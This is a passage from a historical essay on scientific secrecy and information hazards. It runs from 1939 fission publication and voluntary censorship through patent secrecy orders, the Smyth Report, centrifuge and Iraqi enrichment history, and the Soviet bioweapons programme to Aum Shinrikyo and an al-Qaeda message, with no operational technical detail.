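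The formula holds only if the groups decide independently, and in 1939 they did not. Fermi's main reason for publishing in March was that Joliot already had. Joliot pointed to the news from Washington and feared that others would publish even if he did not. When each group expects the others to publish, p rises for all of them, and the pact can fail even if every member wants it to hold. But dependence can also help maintain secrecy. If five groups shared all their information and always reached the same decision, a 20% chance of publishing would mean an 80% chance of secrecy instead of 33%. Szilard's cables were an attempt at something like this, and they might have worked better if Fermi had signed one.

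The French also had money and priority at stake, which the model leaves out. The curse is a reason to regret Joliot's decision only if publishing did more harm than good. When a result is worth publishing, one overcautious group is less likely to keep it secret if several groups can release it. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act without general consent usually do good. The record of 1939 doesn't settle whether publishing did more harm than good, because Germany never built a bomb.

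Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by leaving the decision to a shared institution. American physicists set up such an institution in 1940.

### Physicists censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union largely continued. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper as leverage with the government. Albert Einstein wrote a letter, which reached President Roosevelt, saying that the paper would be published unless someone held it up. The government was in no hurry to take charge of censorship, and at a meeting of its uranium committee in April, an admiral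 suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium-235. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself, and carbon, in the form of graphite, seemed to meet that requirement. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he withheld it after Pegram sided with Szilard and asked him not to publish.

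In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that common uranium, after absorbing neutrons in a reactor, would turn into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, reporting that they had made neptunium, the element that comes just before plutonium in Turner's sequence. Unlike Joliot, who had weighed the risks and decided to publish, they had not seen that their work had anything to do with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

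By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already organising a review system through the National Research Council, an American scientific body. He asked journal editors to send him any uranium papers they were unsure about publishing. A subcommittee of six, including Pegram and Eugene Wigner, read them by post and advised the editors whether to print. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. German troops were now overrunning France, and American physicists who had defended openness in 1939 changed their minds at about the same time, so in this way too their decisions were not independent.

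The arrangement was voluntary, and it worked. It would also have caught McMillan and Abelson's letter, because it did not rely on authors to notice that their own results were dangerous.

Breit could ask for silence partly because he let authors keep the credit. Szilard had worried that young physicists without a reputation would lose most by not publishing, and had suggested paying them extra. Breit promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how Tate kept this promise in 1946, with a list of 18 withheld letters and articles. Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium and had reached the journal in January and March 1941. McMillan and Glenn Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1951, so the five-year delay did not deprive them of recognition. Waterston had received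 less recognition for his paper on gases, which the Royal Society left in its archive.

Delaying publication could not keep other capable physicists from arriving at the idea of plutonium. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to his country's army that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, though he expected it to be neptunium. In December Cockcroft wrote to the British scientific representative in Washington to recommend investigating plutonium. The committee did better at protecting measurements and methods, which take longer to reproduce.

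### Flerov notices the missing papers

The committee could not hide that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and a colleague in Leningrad had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any neutron hitting them. While serving in the Soviet air force, Flerov looked for foreign papers on uranium and found that they had stopped appearing. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that the research had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. He wrote to senior scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin.

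His inference was correct, but its influence is uncertain. *Georgy Nikolaevich Flerov*, published by JINR, the institute where he later worked, records that he was already urging leading physicists to study chain reactions in December 1941. Ten months earlier, the physicist V. A. Maslov had made the case for military work on atomic energy in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), relying mostly on research published abroad. Stalin also had spies, and a scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, says that his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, told him about the British and American plans in early 1942. The New York Review of Books, discussing Holloway's book, says it is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference.

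War work also contributed to the gap in the journals. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, so many American physicists had gone into it that the committee soon had almost nothing left to review. The journals would have gone quiet on fission even without Breit's censorship. To avoid giving anything away, the Americans would have had to keep printing harmless papers on fission by well-known physicists, who were busy with other work.

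### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

Weart makes the strongest claim for the value of this censorship. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured the absorption of neutrons in graphite and found it too high for a reactor. The Germans turned to heavy water, which is also a good moderator but is rare, and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published his own figure for graphite in 1940, the Germans might have stayed with it, and the course of the war might conceivably have been different.

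Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this using the German project's own reports. Physicists express absorption as an area, here in millibarns (mb), and a smaller area means fewer lost neutrons. Fermi and Anderson's secret figure was 3.0 mb. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, had already estimated 3.0 mb from theory in December 1939, and Bothe's experiment was meant to test that estimate. Errors in Fermi's method probably made his figure so low, and the Americans got 4.9 mb when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

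Bothe measured 9.2 mb for graphite from the Siemens company, the purest that Germany made in quantity. To find how much of this came from impurities, he burned the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 mb. He attributed the remaining 7.5 mb, give or take 1, to carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 mb.

Bothe had missed the boron in his graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that about seven atoms per million more than doubled the graphite's absorption. Some of the boron had escaped as vapour when he burned the sample. A colleague who had examined graphite by spectroscopy, which identifies elements from the light they give off, had also found none. Fermi had the same problem in the same month, when his ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as the boron in the graphite should have. Szilard guessed the reason, but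 the graphite manufacturer's physicist told him he was probably wrong.

Hanle, the physicist from Göttingen, found signs of boron in the Siemens graphite by April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged a small boron content and said the true figure for carbon was probably lower than Bothe's. The reviewers still rejected graphite because they thought it was practically impossible to make it any purer. The values from Park and colleagues show that the graphite under review was worse than Fermi's.

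| Graphite | Absorption as measured at the time (mb) | Recalculated with modern data (mb) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Two early American commercial grades | 6.4 to 6.7 | 5.2 to 5.5 |
| Speer, from unusually pure Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

The American advantage came mostly from the raw material. Graphite is made from coke, a residue of oil or coal, and one Pennsylvania refinery happened to produce oil coke with very little boron. Heating it to about 3,000°C then removed other impurities. The physicists could also claim the highest production priority in the country, and they had about 250 tons of graphite made by the end of 1942. Germany had lost its imports of American oil coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. After the defeats of December 1941, the army would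 support only research that was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. The German experiments stayed small; according to Physics Today's *A note on German uranium stores*, one late German reactor would have held about 1.7 tons of heavy water, while the first American one contained nearly 350 tons of graphite.

Some evidence supports Weart. In March 1942 Hanle described a way of extracting boron from graphite for more accurate measurements, but added that it would be worth doing only if carbon was still under consideration. This suggests that Bothe's result had already discouraged further work. After the war a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could always have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg conceded that the manager was probably right. Park and colleagues suspect that the manager was thinking of extra heating,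 which would not have removed the boron. Even if Siemens could have supplied a pure laboratory sample, that would not show it could have supplied hundreds of tons.

If Fermi had published, the Germans might well have questioned Bothe's result sooner and asked Siemens for better graphite. They are much less likely to have built a graphite reactor during the war. A German journal printed the 3 mb figure in 1942, because of an error in a table of neutron data, and the project stayed with heavy water. This is only weak evidence, because the army had already made its decision.

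By not publishing the figure, Fermi also kept it from friendly scientists. Halban and Kowarski were still committed to heavy water when they escaped to Britain in 1940. The British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

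## Government secrecy and declassified nuclear knowledge, 1940 to 1991

American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940 by voluntary agreement. That July, Congress authorized the Patent Office to order any invention in a patent application kept secret, and to withhold the patent, if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 those who disobeyed risked two years in prison. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 of these orders, on roughly one application in 25. They covered radar, synthetic rubber, cryptography and much else. Nearly all of those still in force ended on 30 November 1945.

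Unlike the boycott of German science, the orders created a natural experiment in withholding particular results. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives of the agencies that had advised the Patent Office. He left out patents from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, because most stayed secret after 1945.

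### What the secrecy orders cost

Officials tended to restrict the more important inventions, so a simple comparison of secret patents with other patents would be misleading. Gross instead used the length of secrecy. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year he measured how often later patents cited the secret patents, compared with other patents in the same field, and then calculated

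effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − other, filed in 1945) − (secret − other, filed in 1940).

Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after this adjustment. The difference came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years, but the ideas were not permanently lost. Gross found no such pattern among about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed and decided not to restrict, or among the patents of government contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers.

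Firms were also more likely to stop patenting in a field if a large share of their wartime patent applications in it had been ordered secret. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and firms without government contracts. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that they cut research, because large firms reacted less, even though they would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

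The secrecy orders also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from unrestricted patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

Gross tested whether the policy had protected secrets by tracking 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from open ones. Their use then jumped and stayed high. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. This is good evidence that the orders and wartime censorship together kept sensitive subjects out of print. It is weaker evidence that the enemy lacked the knowledge, since Germany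 had its own radar before the war and newspapers had reported fission in 1939. The study therefore measures the drawbacks of secrecy much better than its military benefits.

### Secret from the start

In most fields, information is free to circulate until an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 reversed this for nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the production of weapons materials. Information on these subjects was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had thought of it, until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The act also ended the sharing of American results with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

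By then the government had published its own history of the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, it released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it for General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* argues that citizens are responsible for national policy and need information to make it wisely.

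Groves also wanted to publish an official account because it would tell everyone who had worked on the project what they could and could not talk about. He let Smyth say which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he expected newspapers to find that out anyway, but withheld the engineering details. Critics objected at the time that the general picture was more valuable than the details, since a country that knew which methods had worked could avoid wasting years on the others.

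Soviet scientists read the Smyth Report closely. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with the two American editions. The translators had worked mainly from the second edition, but they restored a sentence it had dropped about an unexpected problem that nearly stopped the plutonium reactors. The translation circulated so widely that the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read it in a labour camp and lectured on it to other prisoners in a Moscow jail.

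The Soviet Union certainly used the Smyth Report, but it probably did not need it. It had spies inside the Manhattan Project, so it needed the report less than almost any other country did. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had passed on a far more detailed description of the plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that Westerners who passed on secrets saved Soviet scientists about two years. Nobody has a similar figure for the Smyth Report. It may have helped Soviet engineers whom the security services barred from seeing stolen documents, and it gave those who did see them a way to check that they were genuine. Either could have saved some time before the first Soviet test in August 1949.

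The Smyth Report made more difference to scientists who had no information from spies. In October 1945 the Dutch physicist Jacob Kistemaker had a copy for 24 hours and read it through the night. He later said that he had seen the secrecy as a great challenge and wanted to break it. By 1953 his laboratory in Amsterdam had made a few milligrams of enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium, largely without American data. The Netherlands and Norway, neither of which built a bomb, had also opened a joint research reactor in 1951.

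### Atoms for Peace

Officials from the United States, Britain and Canada met regularly after the war to decide what to declassify. In 1948 they acknowledged that a competent enemy would eventually discover any scientific fact for itself, and that keeping it secret after that only slowed their own scientists and those of friendly countries.

After the Soviet test, the officials applied this principle mainly by asking whether a release would help the Soviet Union catch up. In February 1950 they decided to declassify small research reactors, because the Soviet Union clearly had a larger one, France had a small one and Norway was building one. They had also assumed since 1950 that the Russians could make amounts similar to those Kistemaker produced in 1953, when he reproduced the wartime enrichment method of electromagnetic separation. Kistemaker nevertheless believed that his success had forced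 the Americans to release details of the method.

President Eisenhower took declassification much further. In December 1953 he announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and Congress relaxed the Atomic Energy Act the following August. In 1955 scientists from about 70 countries presented about a thousand papers at a United Nations conference in Geneva. The programme helped American companies enter a new industry and was also meant to improve the image of atomic energy while the United States kept building bombs.

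Judging every release by its value to the Soviet Union was flawed because an enrichment method that was obsolete for a superpower could still be attractive to a country without a bomb.

Openness also brought together people who went on to trade in materials. Israeli scientists attended a reactor conference in Norway in August 1953, and the day after it ended the head of Israel's atomic energy commission reportedly visited the Norwegian organiser. In 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which came from Britain, with only limited rights of inspection. Israel could have read in journals about reactors that could make plutonium, but it had to buy the heavy water that allowed it to build one.

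### The centrifuge reports

In 1944 the Manhattan Project gave up on the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, because its models kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, helped develop a reliable one while he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, he travelled around Europe and the United States to promote it, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012). He worked at the University of Virginia in 1958 and 1959, and his progress reports from there, which included diagrams and photographs, seem to have been unclassified.

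By 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission was worried about the proliferation risk of gas centrifuges. Its contractor Union Carbide estimated how long different countries would need to produce bomb material with centrifuges, and revised the estimates in 1964. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives both sets of estimates.

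| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

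Union Carbide estimated that American knowledge would save two or three years for countries that could use it. These were forecasts, but few other cases include any figure for how much information helped.

American secrecy alone could achieve little, because West Germany had the most advanced centrifuge programme outside the Soviet bloc and, like the Netherlands, did not classify its work. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, doubted that anyone could control the technology but thought it "worth trying". In 1960 and 1961, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands informally agreed to classify new centrifuge research (Burr 2015). Details of the talks leaked to a trade publication, and in October 1960 the *New York Times* put the story on its front page, publicising the technology that the talks were meant to keep secret.

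The Virginia reports described a working centrifuge, but it is hard to identify a weapons programme that depended on them. Pakistan relied on designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had stolen, and Iran bought from his network. Other countries could have learned from Zippe himself or from the Germans.

Drawing on the history of 20 countries, Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical resources. If he is right, the secrecy agreement could only delay the spread of centrifuges, and the earlier openness did limited harm.

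Countries that started work after 1960, however, knew that a centrifuge could work, while American experts had believed for more than a decade that it was a dead end. Knowing this may have helped those countries more than any diagram, and newspapers soon reported it.

### Iraq and the obsolete method

Iraq's weapons programme provides much stronger evidence that published research helped. In June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq had bought from France, suspecting that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Later that year Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium and chose electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and had then largely declassified. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that they chose it partly because there was so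 much open literature on it and partly because export controls did not cover the main equipment. Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 after the Gulf War, also report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the Iraqis started from unclassified Manhattan Project data.

The most detailed account of how Iraq used the literature comes from Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in the programme who later left the country. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) summarises his report and interviews. Iraqi agents bought books through front companies and photocopied papers abroad. In 1984 one of them used a friend's student card to enter a university library in Wisconsin and copied some 300 documents.

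Hamza said that the scientists did not trust what they received. They found a wrong equation in a book from the Manhattan Project and could not tell whether the error was accidental or deliberate, so they did experiments to check other published figures, many of which were correct. His evidence needs some caution, because he wrote that the wartime reports were too general to solve the main problems but suggested in interviews that they were extremely useful. Albright and O'Neill warn that he never resolved the inconsistencies they found.

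Western intelligence agencies and independent experts overlooked the project because they didn't expect anyone to choose such an old method. In the spring of 1991 a man who had fled Iraq told them about it, and observers saw trucks moving large round objects that might be parts of magnets. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound west of Baghdad. Guards refused to let them in but allowed some to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy, and Iraqis fired at them. Iraq then admitted to the programme under pressure from the United Nations.

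Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq's whole nuclear effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. It produced very little. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives Iraq's declared output from electromagnetic separation as about 1.3 kg of enriched uranium, all of it far below weapons grade. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes how Iraq also had trouble making large components and had to order some from Europe. Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright was more doubtful and expected technical problems to keep the plants from full production for many years.

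Iraq falls in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. It might have enriched uranium without the American reports. It had physicists who had studied in Britain and worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and Kistemaker had built a small separator in about six years with much less money. But only the United States had described how to use the method on an industrial scale. Iraq had judged centrifuges too difficult in a 1981 review, so without the open literature it would probably have started later or chosen a harder method.

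Iraq did not build a bomb, because the war and the inspections stopped its programme. The literature may even have slowed Iraq down by making electromagnetic separation, an inefficient method, look easy. By the late 1980s the electromagnetic plants were behind schedule, while Iraq's centrifuge group was making steady progress with help from German experts.

### Could anyone design a bomb?

Iraq spent most of its effort on obtaining fissile material. An American experiment in the 1960s suggested that designing a bomb would be much easier than obtaining the material for it. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, as if they worked for a small country. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire a bomb.

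David Dobson and Robert Selden did most of the work. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in the war because they thought designing the easier one would prove too little. To test an idea, they described the test on paper, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. Weapons designers concluded that the bomb would probably have worked. The government released a heavily censored summary in 2003.

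The experiment is good evidence that secrecy could not keep the basic design from capable physicists for long, but weaker evidence of how soon they could have built a bomb. Dobson and Selden did not have to obtain uranium or plutonium or make any components, and people who already knew how to build a bomb gave them their test results. A real programme would have had to run those tests itself and might have misread the results. Iraq was still working on its design in 1991.

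In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article that explained the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced the principle together from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper debate about nuclear weapons. Officials argued that the article was "born secret", meaning classified from its creation, even if every source was public. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade the magazine to publish it. He reasoned that delaying an article was a smaller harm than helping another country to get a hydrogen bomb.

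The ban on *The Progressive*'s article did not last. Researchers found that the government had released a report with similar information by mistake and left it on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine ran the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

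Five countries already had hydrogen bombs in 1979, and there is no public evidence that Morland's article helped another country build one. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so only a country that had the fissile material for one could have used the article. The lawsuit may have been more informative than the article, because the government's sworn statements confirmed that Morland had found something real. Without such confirmation, Hamza's colleagues had struggled to tell good documents from bad ones.

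### Where to draw the line

By the early 1980s, American officials worried more broadly that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful research from universities. They were already in a dispute with academic cryptographers. In August 1982, researchers withdrew more than 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

The National Academy of Sciences had asked a panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, came out that September. The panel found that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal of Western technology, mostly through espionage, legal purchases and illegal sales, and only a small part through open scientific communication. The panel therefore recommended strict protection for a few narrow areas and no restrictions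 on most university research.

For a grey area in between, it proposed limited controls, but only if a technology met all of the following conditions:

- It was developing quickly, and the time from basic science to application was short.
- It had identifiable military uses.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant benefit in the near term.
- The United States was its only source, or other countries that had it protected it as well.

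The last condition is the counterfactual question, and much of the centrifuge research of 1960 would have failed it.

The panel also argued that the United States would be safer trying to stay ahead than trying to hide what it knew. Gross's results support part of this argument, because the wartime orders slowed American inventors too. But the argument applies better to a race between two advanced countries than to Iraq, because even a country far ahead of Iraq could want to keep it from getting a bomb.

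In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which largely followed the panel's approach. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government had to classify the research. Agencies were to decide whether to do so before awarding a grant, and to review the work periodically. Restrictions already in law continued to apply, so information on nuclear weapons was still classified from the moment it was created.

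## What weapons programmes took from published science, 1973 to 2001

Reagan's 1985 directive left molecular biology open to anyone who could get the journals, and some readers worked for a secret Soviet biological weapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Western governments learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

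The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Its leaders approved a huge expansion of the programme a few months before the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) puts the expanded programme at 40 to 50 facilities. Its new purpose was to use genetic engineering, which American scientists were just then inventing, to make germs more useful to an army than natural ones.

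Most of the evidence about what the Soviet biological weapons programme took from Western science comes from its former employees. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the official documents are still secret, so he and Leitenberg relied largely on interviews with scientists from the programme's civilian branch and on their memoirs. These scientists knew what they had read and worked on, but they never had the clearance to learn why the leadership made its decisions.

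### Western journals and Soviet money

American publications had encouraged the Soviet programme once before. Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime programme, wrote an article and a book about biological warfare soon after the Second World War. Some former weapons scientists said that these works were the main reason the Soviet government strengthened its programme in the 1950s.

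They may have overrated Rosebury. The Red Army had captured staff from Japan's large and brutal biological weapons programme in Manchuria, and Moscow also knew that the United States, Britain and Canada were working together on such weapons. Zilinskas himself thinks practical information from the Japanese was the main reason the Soviet programme gained new energy after the war. Rosebury probably confirmed a conclusion that Soviet leaders would have reached anyway.

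The US Defense Department described its biological munitions in unclassified or declassified reports in 1962 and 1972. Leitenberg calls this extremely careless and says that the Soviet Union apparently copied the munitions from these reports.

By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was making little progress. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, had dominated Soviet biology until 1964 with the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev, and few microbiologists understood the new molecular biology. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later claimed that the military had considered closing it.

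Soviet biologists learned from Western journals how far behind they were. Aleksandr Baev, who helped set up the first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology of microorganisms in 1972, recalled a November 1969 paper in *Nature* in which an American team reported isolating a group of bacterial genes. He also noticed news that Congress had set aside $10 million for genetics. In 1972 and 1973, Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published papers showing how to join DNA from different sources.

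Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, probably followed the same news. He wanted the Soviet Union to catch up, and Zilinskas thinks he decided that stressing the military uses was the quickest way to get money. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be invented, but nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered him the most influential person behind the expansion. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and money for science.

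To make his case, Ovchinnikov had to persuade officials that the Americans would also use the new biology for weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, but many Soviet officials did not believe it. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a speculative article about future genetic weapons. Zilinskas suspects, though he has no document to prove it, that Soviet generals took the article for official policy because such an article would have been official policy in their own country. An American double agent was also falsely telling Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, but Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that this deception did not affect the decision.

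Soviet biologists in 1973 fit well into what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, because they could use genetic engineering once they had read about it but would probably have needed years to invent it after Lysenko's suppression of Soviet genetics. The published papers therefore made a real difference to what the weapons programme could attempt. But keeping the papers from Soviet readers would have meant keeping them from nearly everyone, and the same techniques were used to make the human insulin that diabetics began receiving in 1982.

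The programme got less out of genetic engineering than its leaders had hoped. Its laboratories altered some germs, but in 1990 its stockpiled weapons still contained only unmodified strains. Its worst known accident, a release of anthrax spores in Sverdlovsk in 1979, killed more than 60 people. The spores came from a military plant where scientists had started work in 1949, so molecular biology papers had little to do with those deaths.

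### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far fewer resources than the Soviet Union but more than most terrorist groups. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, including trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse. After the cult did badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to help bring the apocalypse about.

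*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, to reconstruct the cult's weapons work. Bleek, who worked on the report in its first stages, summarises an earlier edition of it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The cult seems to have taken little useful from the biological literature. Asahara chose his first agent, botulinum toxin, after asking his disciples for the most potent poison. Members travelled to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that would cause earthquakes. When the cult turned to anthrax in 1992, it obtained only a harmless strain used for vaccines. Two members later said they had planned to make the strain dangerous by "genetic engineering", and Danzig and colleagues suggest that the members may have had a published technique in mind. Nobody has shown that the cult had the materials for it,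 and Bleek thinks the work was almost certainly beyond its members.

In 1990 and 1993, cult members sprayed tons of material from trucks and a rooftop in and around Tokyo. Their targets included the parliament, Narita airport and two American naval bases. The attacks appear to have harmed no one. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but did not fall ill. Neighbours complained about the smell from the rooftop spraying, and the police took samples but did not test them until 1995.

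The cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous organism. Bleek argues that it would probably have failed even with one, because it was also incapable of several later steps. The head of its biological work, Seiichi Endo, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the report came out, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

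Aum did better with chemistry. German chemists had discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938, and by the 1990s its chemistry had been in the open literature for decades. Danzig said that in chemical work an appropriately trained person can "follow the recipe". Cult members released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. In *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, Zanders (2016) reports that the Tokyo attack eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500.

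Even this success was partial, although the cult had access to hundreds of millions of dollars and attacked a crowded, enclosed space, as the terrorism historian Peter Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel (2026). Aum's chemists were unlikely to have discovered nerve agents themselves, so published chemistry probably contributed to the deaths. But withholding a paper in the 1990s could not have prevented them, because the knowledge had long been public.

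### The message of April 1999

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, who had run al-Qaeda's military committee. The computers held a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Atif. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reprint part of the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy.

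Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the extreme danger of biological and chemical weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy did this by repeatedly expressing concern that anyone could make them from easily available materials.

He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) calls this prediction greatly exaggerated.

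Cohen had revealed no technique, so a reviewer looking for dangerous technical content would have found none. The harm, if there was any, came from telling an enemy which weapon Americans feared. The Geneva Protocol's ban on germ weapons reportedly drew Japan's attention to them in the same way. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but the most attractive part of this message, that the weapons were easy to make, was largely false.

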